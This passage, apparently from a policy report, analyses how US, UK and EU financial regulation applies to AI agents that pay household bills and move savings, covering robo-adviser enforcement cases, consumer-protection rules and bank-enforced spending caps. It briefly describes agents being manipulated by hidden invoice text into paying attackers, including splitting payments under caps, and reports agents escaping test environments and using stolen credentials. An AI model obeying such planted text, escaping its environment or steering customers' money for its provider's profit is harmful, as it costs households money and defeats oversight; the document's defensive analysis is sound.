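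### How the SEC applied the duty to software

In 2016 the Massachusetts Securities Division wrote that fully automated robo-advisers "may be inherently unable" to carry out a fiduciary's obligations, partly because they learned little about each client and some disclaimed the duty in their contracts. SEC staff took a more favourable view in guidance issued in February 2017, which Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reproduces. The guidance treats robo-advisers as fiduciaries, like any other registered adviser, and suggests how they can meet their obligations.

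The staff began with disclosure, because a client who never meets an adviser may have to rely on it entirely. They suggested that a robo-adviser explain what its algorithm does, what it assumes, when people might override it and how closely they monitor individual accounts. They also wanted clients to know about conflicts of interest that come with third-party software. In their example, a third party supplies the algorithm at a discount, and the algorithm steers clients into products on which that third party earns a fee. An AI agent provider would have the same conflict if it got its savings comparisons at a discount from a company paid by partner banks. The staff advised presenting the important disclosures before sign-up, in pop-up boxes if necessary, and making them readable on a phone.

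An adviser may recommend only what suits the client, so a robo-adviser's questionnaire has to collect enough information to judge that. The staff had seen questionnaires that left clients no room to add context and systems that could not ask follow-up questions. They suggested flagging contradictory answers, such as when a client who cannot afford any loss asks for maximum growth. If a client rejects the recommended portfolio for an unsuitable one, the robo-adviser should consider explaining why another might be better. An AI agent could explain this more naturally in conversation. The staff also cautioned against implying that a service considers information it ignores. An agent that sees only one of a household's three bank accounts could easily give the impression that it considers all three.

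The Act also requires each registered adviser to have a written compliance programme, review it every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. For robo-advisers, the staff suggested testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards, supervising outside developers, and telling clients about code changes that could materially affect their portfolios. The last suggestion would matter a great deal for agents, because Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 handled demands for repeat payment in opposite ways in the *Agent Money Benchmark*. A provider that switched from one to the other would have a material change to report to its clients.

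### The suitability test in the European Union

The EU's main investment law, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), has applied since January 2018. A firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, ability to bear losses, objectives and tolerance for risk, and may recommend only what suits the answers. Under the directive's detailed rules, the firm remains fully responsible for this assessment when it uses an automated system.

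The firm must also consider whether a cheaper or simpler equivalent product would meet the client's needs. Portfolio managers, and advisers who call themselves independent, may not keep commissions from third parties. Other advisers may keep a commission only if they disclose it and it improves the service to the client. The UK bans commissions on most retail investment advice. A robo-adviser that manages portfolios in the EU therefore could not resolve the conflict by disclosing it, although a US adviser often can.

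MiFID II covers deposits only if they are "structured", meaning that the return depends on something like a share index. It does not cover an ordinary savings account, so its stricter rules would not help the household in the conflict case.

### Schwab's undisclosed cash allocations

Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, charged no advisory fee but required clients to keep a preset share of their portfolios in cash, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022). Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount. But according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Schwab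 moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

Three Schwab subsidiaries settled in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings, which covered March 2015 to November 2018. They agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, made up of about $52 million in repaid gains and interest and a $135 million penalty.

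The Schwab case closely resembles the conflict case. Suppose a Schwab client had a $40,000 portfolio with 10% in cash. That $4,000 is the sum the agent moves in the conflict case, and if it earned two percentage points less than it could have elsewhere, the client lost $80 a year. In each case the company's software put the money where the company would profit, and the account statement would have shown nothing wrong. The main difference is that Schwab advertised its service as free of hidden fees, while the agent provider may have promised nothing about savings rates. A registered adviser would not be protected by saying nothing, because it has to disclose its conflicts whether or not anyone asks.

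Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022) quotes a statement in which Schwab defended the arrangement, saying that clients could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting it hold some of their money in cash, and that it did not hide that it earned revenue this way. This could have been a good deal for some clients. A typical robo-adviser's fee of 0.25% a year would cost $100 on $40,000, so a client who lost $80 on the cash would be $20 better off. But clients could not make that comparison if Schwab told them the cash was there to improve their returns.

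InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the clients' own lawsuit shortly before the settlement. The clients had alleged that the cash in Schwab's portfolios cost investors as much as $500 million in missed gains. The SEC's investigation drew on its examiners' work inside Schwab, an advantage that private clients lack. Nobody has comparable power to inspect an agent provider that only moves money between savings accounts.

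### What the SEC's cases have in common

The SEC's other cases over automated investing involved smaller sums than Schwab's, although BlueCrest's came close:

| Firm | Year | What the SEC found | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | 2018 | Claimed to watch all accounts for trades that would cancel a tax benefit, but did not | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable | 2018 | Published misleading performance figures | $80,000 |
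| BlueCrest | 2020 | Did not tell fund investors enough about an algorithm that performed worse than its human traders | $170 million |
| Schwab | 2022 | Misled clients about why it held their money in cash | $187 million |
| Betterment | 2023 | Did not tell clients that it had cut back its daily scans for tax savings | $9 million |

BlueCrest was a hedge fund manager, not a robo-adviser, but Debevoise uses its case to show that a vague reference to "quantitative strategies" is poor disclosure. Betterment's case comes closest to a software fault. The company had changed how often its program scanned accounts and had also made coding errors, and the SEC found that more than 25,000 accounts missed about $4 million in tax benefits.

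All five cases mainly concerned what the firm told its clients. The SEC did not accuse Schwab of breaking the law simply by holding the cash, and Schwab agreed to hire a consultant to review its disclosures, advertising and marketing, not its portfolios. The SEC has therefore enforced the fiduciary duty on automated advisers largely as a duty not to mislead. Judging by these cases, a provider that clearly disclosed its commission might be able to keep steering households to the 2% account.

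### The conflicts rule that the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stronger rule. A broker or adviser that used predictive technology with investors would have had to find any conflict that put its own interest first, then eliminate it or neutralise its effect. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) describes the aim as preventing firms from using the technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investors' expense. Disclosure would not have been enough, so Schwab could not have complied by explaining its cash allocation better if the algorithm still put Schwab's revenue first.

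The industry thought the proposal far too broad. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, objected to its compliance burdens and warned that it could discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Critics also complained that the definition of predictive technology could reach an ordinary spreadsheet. This was a fair complaint, since the proposal covered almost any computation that guides investment decisions. The SEC could have narrowed the definition to software that picks products for customers, but under new leadership it withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC committed to issuing a new proposal if it returns to the subject.

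Even in its original form, the rule would not have helped the household in the conflict case. It covered only brokers and investment advisers, and a company that moves money between deposit accounts is usually neither.

### What regulators have said about agents in 2026

Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees advisers, said in January that firms should not replace human judgment with AI that both recommends and executes (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). In February he acknowledged that it was still unclear whether an AI tool's output might count as investment advice, whether the tool might require registration, and who would be responsible for its errors (Vigilant, *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management*, 2026).

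In the spring, SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules and said firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). This principle works well for a robo-adviser, which runs its own software on its clients' accounts. It is much less helpful when a customer connects another company's agent to a brokerage account, as Robinhood now allows, because the broker can say that the customer deployed the agent.

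Seven House Democrats raised that problem with Atkins in June (Foster and Sherman 2026). They noted that trading platforms disclaim any duty to supervise or audit outside agents, while the agents' developers operate largely outside securities law. They asked when a developer must register, whether it owes users a fiduciary duty, and whether using an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations. They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues behind the 2023 proposal.

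The SEC's staff came closest to drawing a line in April, in a statement on software for trading crypto securities. The staff will not object if certain providers operate without registering as brokers, provided that users set their own parameters and make their own decisions. Katten's *SEC Outlines Time-Limited Path Forward for Crypto User Interface Providers* compares this with older relief for websites that let investors sort market data themselves. The new relief excludes providers that recommend investments or execute trades, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and it lapses after five years unless the SEC acts. An agent that picks a fund and buys it would fall outside such relief.

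SEC enforcement has declined. The agency brought 348 actions and obtained about $1.1 billion in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), although SEC leaders say they do not measure success by such figures. Examinations may matter more for automated advice. Dorsey's *SEC 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025) lists checks on whether advisers describe their automated tools accurately and whether the advice meets the advisers' obligations. The 2027 priorities include fee-related conflicts, according to Almazora's *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (2026).

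### When moving cash becomes securities advice

If an agent moves $4,000 from a household's checking account to a savings account that pays 4%, the Advisers Act does not apply, because US law generally does not treat bank deposits as securities. If the agent then moves the money to a money-market fund that yields slightly more, a provider that earns anything from the service may be acting as an investment adviser. A money-market fund, which holds short-term debt and tries to keep each share worth $1, looks much like a savings account to a household, but its shares are securities and deposit insurance does not cover them.

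A provider could argue that its agent is only a tool and that the household made the decision. This is plausible if the household names the fund and the agent places the order, but weak if the household asked the agent to "put spare cash wherever it earns most", because the agent then chooses the investment. The exclusion for newspapers and other publishers would not help either, since it protects general commentary, not advice based on one household's balances.

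The provider in the conflict case owes no duty under the Act for moving $4,000 into a savings account at 2%, but it might owe one for putting the money in a money-market fund at 2%, even though the household loses $80 a year either way. A provider could avoid that duty by limiting its agent to deposits. The Act also generally excludes banks from its definition of an adviser, so a bank's own agent could recommend a money-market fund without making the bank an investment adviser. Regulation Best Interest would apply, however, if the bank's brokerage arm made the recommendation.

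Registration might close part of the gap. In the SEC's view, an adviser's fiduciary duty covers its whole relationship with a client, within the agreed scope. A registered provider that agreed to manage all of a household's cash could therefore owe the household a duty of loyalty when choosing its savings account, but the provider could write its contract to exclude deposits.

### Which lessons carry over to agents

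Disclosure requirements for robo-advisers can also apply to AI agents, but the timing has to change. A robo-adviser can list most of its conflicts at sign-up because it knows which funds it will use. An agent that searches the market may not find the bank that pays its provider a commission until months later. The household would need to hear about the commission and the rate available elsewhere when the agent proposes the account.

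The 2017 guidance on testing also applies to AI agents, but it is not sufficient for them. A robo-adviser usually picks from a fixed menu of funds, and the same answers to its questionnaire normally produce the same portfolio, so a tester can run thousands of invented clients through it and inspect every result. An agent can encounter any payee, website or email, and the models in *Bank-World* often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed it on another. A provider would have to repeat each test many times and include hostile inputs, such as the invoice in the manipulation case, which a robo-adviser would never read.

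Asset-based fees are the simplest protection against steering. A provider that charged 0.25% a year on savings would earn $10 on the $4,000 whichever account its agent chose. A household with the 4% account would keep $150 after the fee, compared with $80 from the 2% account with no fee. Schwab gave up its advisory fee and earned money on the cash instead, so a free agent raises the question of who is paying for it.

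The same fee works badly for an agent that also pays bills and debts, because it gives the provider a slight incentive to keep money in the account. If the household used the $4,000 to pay off a credit card balance at 20%, it would save $800 a year in card interest and give up $160 in savings interest, but the provider would lose its $10 fee. A flat subscription avoids that incentive, although it costs small savers a larger share of their savings.

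Supervision is the hardest part of robo-adviser regulation to apply to AI agents. A robo-adviser usually keeps each client's investments with one broker, so an examiner can compare its promises, code and trades in one place. An agent may take an instruction in one company's chat, move money from an account at a second company and open a new account at a third. The SEC found Schwab's internal analysis because it had authority over the firm that chose the cash allocation. To find similar evidence about an agent, a regulator would need access to the provider's commission agreements and standing instructions as well as the banks' records.

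## Consumer duty and unfair-practice rules

Fiduciary duties depend on the relationship between a company and its customer. An agent provider can often avoid them by moving only bank deposits, or by arguing that it never agreed to act on the household's behalf. The UK's Consumer Duty and the US ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices apply to how a company treats its customers, whether or not it is a fiduciary.

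### What the Consumer Duty requires

The FCA has applied the Consumer Duty to products on sale since July 2023 and to those no longer on sale since July 2024. It covers firms that the FCA authorises or registers, including banks and payment firms, when they serve retail customers. Its overall principle, Principle 12 in the FCA's Handbook, is that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers".

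Three cross-cutting rules apply to everything such a firm does. It must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. The Handbook defines good faith as honesty, fair and open dealing, and conduct that matches customers' reasonable expectations. The firm may still seek a profit, and the FCA says that good faith does not make it a fiduciary.

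The Duty then sets four outcomes. Products and services must meet the needs of the customers they are aimed at. The price must be reasonable for the benefits, though it need not be the lowest on the market. Communications must help customers make informed decisions in time. Customer support must let people use what they bought, and complain or leave without unreasonable obstacles.

A firm must also monitor the results its customers get, including whether some groups do worse than others, and its board must review a report on this at least once a year. If the firm finds that it has caused customers foreseeable harm, it must put that right, which can mean compensating people who never complained.

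Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself. They can complain to the firm, which normally has 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment and eight weeks for most others. If they are dissatisfied with the answer or don't receive one, they can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman's decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and the maximum award is above £400,000. The FCA can also fine the firm and require it to compensate everyone affected.

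### An authorised provider in the mistake and conflict cases

If a payment firm authorised by the FCA runs the agent that pays $2,400 on a $240 bill, a refund under the UK rules depends on whether the household consented to the payment, while the main issue under the Duty is whether the firm could have foreseen the harm. Agents in *Bank-World* paid full balances when only instalments were due, so a provider can hardly claim that a wrong amount was unforeseeable. If the firm let the agent pay ten times the usual bill without asking, the ombudsman could well order it to compensate the household for whatever the electricity company did not refund. A firm that had tested its agent thoroughly, queried unusual amounts and helped the household recover the money might have complied with the Duty despite the error.

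A firm that asked for approval might still fail the consumer understanding outcome if, for example, the screen showed the payee in large type and the amount in small type.

In the conflict case, the provider could argue that its choice of the 2% account falls outside the Duty, because advice about an ordinary savings account is not a regulated activity in the UK. But for payment firms the Duty also covers activities connected with their payment services, and choosing where the $4,000 goes is hard to separate from sending it there.

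If the Duty applies, the household's best argument is the rule on good faith. People who ask an agent to find a savings account reasonably expect it to look for a good one, not one that pays the agent's provider. A firm that had clearly said it compared only partner banks would have a stronger defence. The Duty's outcome on price helps the household less, because an account paying 2% can still be fair value. When the FCA challenged UK banks over low savings rates in 2023, it made the banks with the lowest rates justify them but did not set a minimum.

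A provider that monitored its customers' results would notice the missing $80 a year, even if the household never did. If 10,000 customers had each moved $4,000 into the 2% account, they would together be losing $800,000 a year, and the provider's records would show the transfers and the commission.

### What the Mills Review found

The FCA opened a review of AI in retail finance in January and published it on 6 July 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI*, 2026). Sheldon Mills, who led the review, concluded in *The Mills Review* (2026) that the regulatory framework, including the Consumer Duty, remains sound. He helped build the Duty at the FCA, so he has a stake in that conclusion. The firms and other bodies that responded wanted to know how the existing system applies to AI and did not ask for a different one.

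Mills describes five roles a person can have alongside an AI system, which are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator uses AI as a tool, while an observer sets limits and watches the system act. Mills finds that the Duty works well for the first three roles. Compliance becomes harder to show when the customer only approves actions the AI has prepared, and harder still when the customer is an observer. Consent given once may not be enough for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, and the customer may lose money before noticing. A household whose agent pays its bills unattended is an observer, the role in which Mills expects compliance to be hardest to show.

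The FCA's perimeter, the boundary around activities that need its authorisation, comes under strain earlier, when AI starts making personal recommendations. A general-purpose chatbot can recommend financial products without the obligations of an authorised firm. Mills expects referral fees, paid placement and subscriptions to develop around these chatbots, possibly before regulators adapt.

A survey of 5,026 UK adults found that about 26% trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Only around two in five correctly identified how much protection they would have when using these tools for advice. One in five would use AI that acts alone on preset instructions or goals, while 36% would use AI that only makes recommendations. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are a rough guide to what people will do.

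For the household with $4,000, protection could depend on who sends the money. If a chatbot suggests the 2% account and the household makes the transfer itself, the chatbot's provider is probably outside the Duty and the household cannot take it to the ombudsman. If the same company's agent makes the transfer through open banking, the company needs authorisation and is therefore subject to the Duty. The bank that offers the 2% account is an authorised firm in both cases, so the FCA could at least question whether its account and commission payments give customers fair value.

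Mills made seven recommendations, and three bear directly on household agents:

- The FCA should review, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose AI to manage money. It should then decide whether to change its guidance or ask the government to move the perimeter.
- It should clarify how the Duty applies as AI becomes more autonomous, including how firms can prove good results when their systems keep changing.
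- It should lead work on a framework for AI agents that covers identity, liability and verifiable mandates, with stated limits and a way to revoke them. Mills would build this into standards for open finance, which extends open banking to products such as savings and insurance, though he concedes that those may arrive later than the agents.

He also wants the FCA to seek direct powers under the UK's general consumer law. The Competition and Markets Authority already enforces that law against all kinds of companies and can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A provider that hid its commission could break that law even if it didn't need an FCA licence.

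In the FCA's view, people who consult a general-purpose chatbot about money do not get regulated advice from it. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this view needs closer examination and that the existing perimeter may already reach further than the FCA accepts. If he is right, a chatbot that recommends particular funds to a particular person may need authorisation now. That would not help the household in the conflict case, because even a human adviser does not need authorisation to recommend an ordinary savings account.

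The FCA's response has been cautious. It is adding six of the recommendations to existing work and plans to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (19 October 2026). It also urged AI providers to be clearer about the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance, but did not require them to be. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice before the end of the year, without changing the Duty.

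### The US ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices

The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, the part of the Dodd-Frank Act that created the CFPB, bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. The ban applies to anyone who offers consumers a financial product or service, including financial advice and payment processing, whether or not they hold a licence. An agent provider that compares accounts and sends payments appears to be covered. A provider that only passes purchases to a digital wallet could argue that the wallet company provides the payment service.

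A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. A provider that advertised an agent that "never overpays" would be open to a deception claim in the mistake case.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A provider can fail this test without having promised anything, but the test involves weighing costs. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers and its agent overpays an electricity bill by $2,160 for one customer in every thousand each year. The overpayments total $216,000 a year. If a check on unusual amounts would cost $30,000 a year, leaving it out looks unfair. But if electricity companies refund nine-tenths of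 the money, the lasting loss falls to $21,600, less than the cost of the check. The CFPB would then have to rely on other harm, such as late fees and bounced payments while households waited for refunds. Customers who could easily have set a limit themselves may also have been able to avoid the injury.

A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with customers' understanding of a product's terms. It is also abusive to take unreasonable advantage of customers who do not understand the risks, cannot protect their own interests, or reasonably rely on the company to act in their interests. The reliance test comes closest to a duty of loyalty. It fits the conflict case well because a provider that sells an agent as working for the customer invites that reliance, then profits from it by choosing the 2% account. No published decision has yet applied the reliance test to an AI agent.

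### The Hello Digit case

The closest precedent for a household agent that makes costly mistakes is the CFPB's action against Hello Digit, whose app saved money for its users. Customers gave the app access to their checking accounts, and an algorithm analysed the data, decided how much each customer should save and started the transfers automatically (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company*, 2022). The money went to accounts at other institutions held in Hello Digit's name (Goodwin, *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company*, 2022).

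Hello Digit said that its app "never transfers more than you can afford" and offered a no-overdraft guarantee, according to National Law Review's *CFPB targets fintech faulty automated savings algorithm*. But the algorithm routinely took too much, and customers' banks charged them overdraft fees. Hello Digit had promised to reimburse those fees but often refused. It also told customers that it would not keep interest earned on their money, but it kept a significant amount from as early as mid-2017, according to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*.

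On 10 August 2022, the CFPB announced a consent order, a type of settlement, requiring Hello Digit to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers whose claims for overdraft fees it had refused. The order also barred the company from misrepresenting its savings tool. Finextra's *Hello Digit fined $2.7m after algo caused customers overdraft fees* reports that Oportun, a lender, had bought Hello Digit in late 2021.

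Like an agent provider, Hello Digit was not the customers' bank but had standing permission to move their money, and its software chose the amount and the day. The transfers were probably authorised under Regulation E, since customers had agreed to let the algorithm decide, so they would have had little claim against their banks. The case raised the problems of both the mistake and conflict cases, because the software took the wrong amounts and the company earned money from where it put customers' savings.

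The Hello Digit case is a limited precedent, though, for an agent that simply makes mistakes. The CFPB charged the company with deception, so the violation lay in its broken promises rather than its faulty algorithm. A provider whose terms warn that its agent makes errors has not made the same promises, and the CFPB would have to show that its conduct was unfair or abusive. The redress was also small, since $68,145 would repay only about 1,950 overdraft fees at $35 each, a common charge. The order came about five years after the company began keeping customers' interest.

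### Companies that no financial regulator examines

The ban on unfair practices lets regulators punish a company after the harm. Under supervision, examiners regularly visit a firm and read its internal records, so they can find problems before customers complain, as SEC examiners did at Schwab. The CFPB supervises large banks and certain other financial firms, but a general technology company may never be examined.

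In late 2024 the CFPB adopted a rule to supervise payment apps handling more than 50 million transactions a year. An AI agent provider of similar size would have been an obvious candidate for the same supervision, but Congress repealed the rule in May 2025. That September the CFPB was proposing to supervise fewer firms in four other markets, including debt collection and international money transfers. According to Orrick's *State attorneys general issue joint letters opposing the CFPB proposals* (2025), a coalition of 19 state attorneys general objected that the changes would "dramatically shrink" the CFPB's oversight.

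Enforcement shrank too. In March 2025 the CFPB dropped a lawsuit accusing Zelle's operator and three large banks of failing to protect customers from fraud. That summer Congress cut the cap on the agency's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. The CFPB can still bring a case like the one against Hello Digit, but it has less money and its leaders have shown less interest in doing so.

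The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices by technology companies under its own statute, which has no separate ban on abusive practices. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it much harder for the FTC to win refunds for customers from a company it is suing for the first time. An FTC order could therefore stop a provider from steering savings without getting customers their $80 back.

Bank examiners oversee banks' own agents, but the guidance for those agents is less specific. On 17 April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new guidance from the three main federal bank regulators on managing the risks of the statistical and AI models that banks use. The guidance's formal scope excludes generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the ABA Banking Journal notes that banks will face no supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance.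 The ban on unfair practices still applies to banks' agents and to the liability terms that regulators are now examining.

### What the attorneys general asked of Congress

States have taken up some of this enforcement. New York's attorney general sued Zelle's operator five months after the CFPB dropped its case. State attorneys general can enforce the federal ban against most companies, including technology firms, and every state also has its own law against deceptive practices. Many of these state laws let customers sue, which the federal ban does not, and some let them recover two or three times their loss. That may make it easier for a household with a $2,160 claim to find a lawyer.

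On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. Their letter went to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists five demands:

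- expert federal oversight of safety testing
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions made by experienced people free of profit pressure
- international cooperation on the pace of AI development
- no federal override of state laws, and full power for states to enforce federal protections

The letter responds to incidents in which AI companies' agents got out of test environments. In one of them, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The letter mainly concerns how companies develop AI and names the financial system as one of several things at risk. It does not propose a refund rule or a duty of loyalty for agents that pay household bills.

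The last demand could still matter to households more than the other four. If Congress passed an AI law that overrode state consumer laws, an agent provider's customers could lose their right to sue under those laws while federal enforcement was weak. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, notes that federal banking agencies had instead left agents out of their guidance that year.

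### How the two regimes compare with a fiduciary duty

| | UK Consumer Duty | US ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices | Fiduciary duty in agency law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | Firms the FCA authorises or registers | Companies offering consumer financial services, licensed or not | Companies that agree to act for the customer and under the customer's control |
| Mistake: $2,160 too much | Breach if the firm should have foreseen and prevented the error | Violation if the provider misled customers or allowed a harmful pattern of errors | Provider owes the money if the payment exceeded its authority |
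| Conflict: $80 a year | Probable breach if the household expected a proper search | Possible violation if the provider misled the household or exploited its trust | Provider owes the $80 a year and its commission, unless the household gave informed consent |
| Who can act | FCA, or the customer through the ombudsman | CFPB and state attorneys general | The customer, in court |

The Consumer Duty requires firms to look for harm before anyone complains, which a fiduciary duty usually does not. This helps with small, unnoticed losses, which few households would take to court. The US ban on unfair practices covers advertising and sign-up pages, so it can apply before a company has agreed to act for anyone. Regulators can also enforce it without first settling whether a provider that calls itself a software company is legally an agent.

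A fiduciary duty is stricter than the Consumer Duty or the US ban on unfair practices about commissions that cost the customer nothing. Neither rule would clearly forbid a provider from collecting an undisclosed fee from the bank that pays 4% interest, but agency law requires the household's informed consent.

Neither consumer regime guarantees a refund for a rare error by a careful provider. A UK household would have to rely on the bank refund rules, and a US household on its contract with the provider or on agency law.

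## Spending caps and other safeguards

Consumer law mostly acts after money has left the account. A household can limit the damage beforehand by restricting how much money its agent can reach, whom it can pay and how long its access lasts. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* predicts that banks will need such permissions for agents, including spending thresholds, lists of approved providers and mandatory confirmation by a person. How well these limits work depends on who enforces them. A bank that applies a $500 cap will refuse a $2,400 payment even if the agent has misread something, while a cap written into the agent's instructions holds only if the agent follows them.

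### The most an agent can lose

Before anyone notices a problem, a household can lose at most

L = min(B, n × c, M)

where B is the balance the agent can reach, n is the number of payments it can make before someone stops it, c is the cap per payment and M is the cap per period, such as a month. The loss cannot exceed the smallest of the three amounts.

Suppose the agent can reach the whole $6,000 in the joint account, the household notices after ten payments, and the caps are $500 a payment and $1,500 a month. Ten payments of $500 would total $5,000, but the monthly cap limits the loss to $1,500. The $500 cap reduces the maximum loss further only if the household notices after one or two payments.

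The formula covers a single period. If the cap resets on the first of each month, an agent could send $1,500 on the 31st and another $1,500 the next day. A cap on total spending over any 30 consecutive days would prevent that. The formula also assumes that every payment is subject to the same caps, which is often untrue.

### Caps per payment and per period

Some spending caps apply only to the agent, not to the bank account itself. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that travels with an agent and marks each kind of action as allowed, denied or in need of a person's decision. Separate software can check the file as the agent works, which is safer than trusting the AI model to follow it. But the company running the agent controls both the file and the software, and neither stops a thief who logs in to the bank directly.

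*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes enforcing payment limits outside the agent. A program on a blockchain would hold the money and block any payment that went beyond limits the user had signed. A bank can enforce such limits without a blockchain, and British banks already do so for variable recurring payments, in which a customer approves a series of payments once and a licensed firm then sends them.

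Under Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026), the UK technical standard for these payments, the customer's consent names the payee's account, the maximum per payment, the maximum per period and an expiry date. The firm must let the customer choose these limits or change the ones it has filled in. Once the customer has approved the consent at the bank with strong customer authentication, the firm can send payments while the customer is away, and the bank must reject any payment outside the limits. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs* gives the example of £100 a payment and £1,000 a calendar month. One consent can carry up to six period caps, from a day to a year.

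These caps can still allow more spending than the household expects. The bank treats each consent separately, and a customer can give any number of them, so two consents of $300 a month for the same electricity company allow payments of $600 a month.

A cap can also allow less than its stated amount. If it follows the calendar month, the bank reduces it in proportion for the first month. In one example from the FAQs, a cap of £31 a month that starts on 15 October allows only £17 before November. A household that set a $300 cap that day could spend about $165 in October, so its $240 bill would fail. Refunds don't restore the allowance, so a household that gets an overpayment back may still have to wait until the next month to pay the right amount.

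Until recently, the nine largest British banks had to support these payments only for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. On 2 June 2026 the industry launched a scheme to extend them to businesses and government, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative UK banks and fintechs launch new payment scheme* (2026). The FCA said in *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative* that it expected rival schemes to follow. An agent provider with the right licence could use such a scheme to pay a household's electricity bill within limits that the bank enforces.

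### Approved payees

A British consent of this kind names the payee's account, so in the manipulation case the bank would refuse to pay the fraudster, whatever the amount. A thief who stole the agent's access could use it for little besides payments to the household's electricity supplier.

That protection depends on the payee being fixed. The UK standards also allow a version in which the bank, by contract, lets the payment firm authenticate the customer. The consent then does not name a payee, and the firm specifies one with each payment.

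A fraudster can also try to get onto the list of approved payees, for example by emailing that the electricity company has changed its bank details. The agent might then ask for a new consent, and a busy person might approve it. Broad entries are also a weakness, because a household that approves a large online marketplace may in effect approve every seller on it.

An agent needs an overall spending cap as well as a cap for each payee. If it may send $100 to any new payee, an attacker can take $1,000 by hiding text that tells it to pay ten accounts. Dakota, a payments company, requires customers who add a payee to an existing mandate to set a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments, because each new payee would otherwise bring a new budget.

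### The four cases under these caps

If the bank enforces the $500 and $1,500 caps on everything the agent sends, it refuses the $2,400 payment in the mistake case. The household loses nothing directly, but the bill stays unpaid until someone notices, which could mean a late fee. Smaller errors would get through, such as paying $420 instead of $240 or paying the right amount twice. Only a cap of about $300 a month for that payee would stop them.

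In the manipulation case, the bank refuses a single payment of $1,500 but accepts three of $500. The attacker can write that split into the hidden text, or the agent may try smaller amounts after the refusal to finish its task. If the agent has already paid the $240 electricity bill that month, the attacker can get $1,260. A cap of $100 a month on total payments to new payees would reduce that to $100.

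In the stolen-access case, the agent's caps limit the thieves only if they stole a credential that the bank issued to the agent alone. If they stole the household's own login, they can take $3,000 or whatever the bank's general limit on online transfers allows. A cap in the agent provider's software makes no difference, because the thieves never use that software.

| Case | No caps | $500 a payment, $1,500 a month | Same caps, plus $100 a month for all new payees |
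|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | $2,160 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Manipulation | $1,500 | Up to $1,500 if split | $100 |
| Stolen access, agent's own credential | $3,000 | $1,500 | $100 |
| Stolen access, household's bank login | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Conflict | $80 a year | $80 a year once the money has moved | $80 a year if the household approves the account |

Spending caps don't address the conflict of interest. A $1,500 monthly limit would spread the $4,000 transfer over three months, but it would slow a transfer to the 4% account just as much, and a household that wants help with its savings would raise the limit. The UK's sweeping rules are more relevant because a savings account qualifies only if it can help customers earn more interest, but an account paying 2% would still qualify if the customer's current account pays nothing. Acharya concedes more generally that an agent can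 still act in undesirable ways within its permitted scope.

### India's limits on delegated payments

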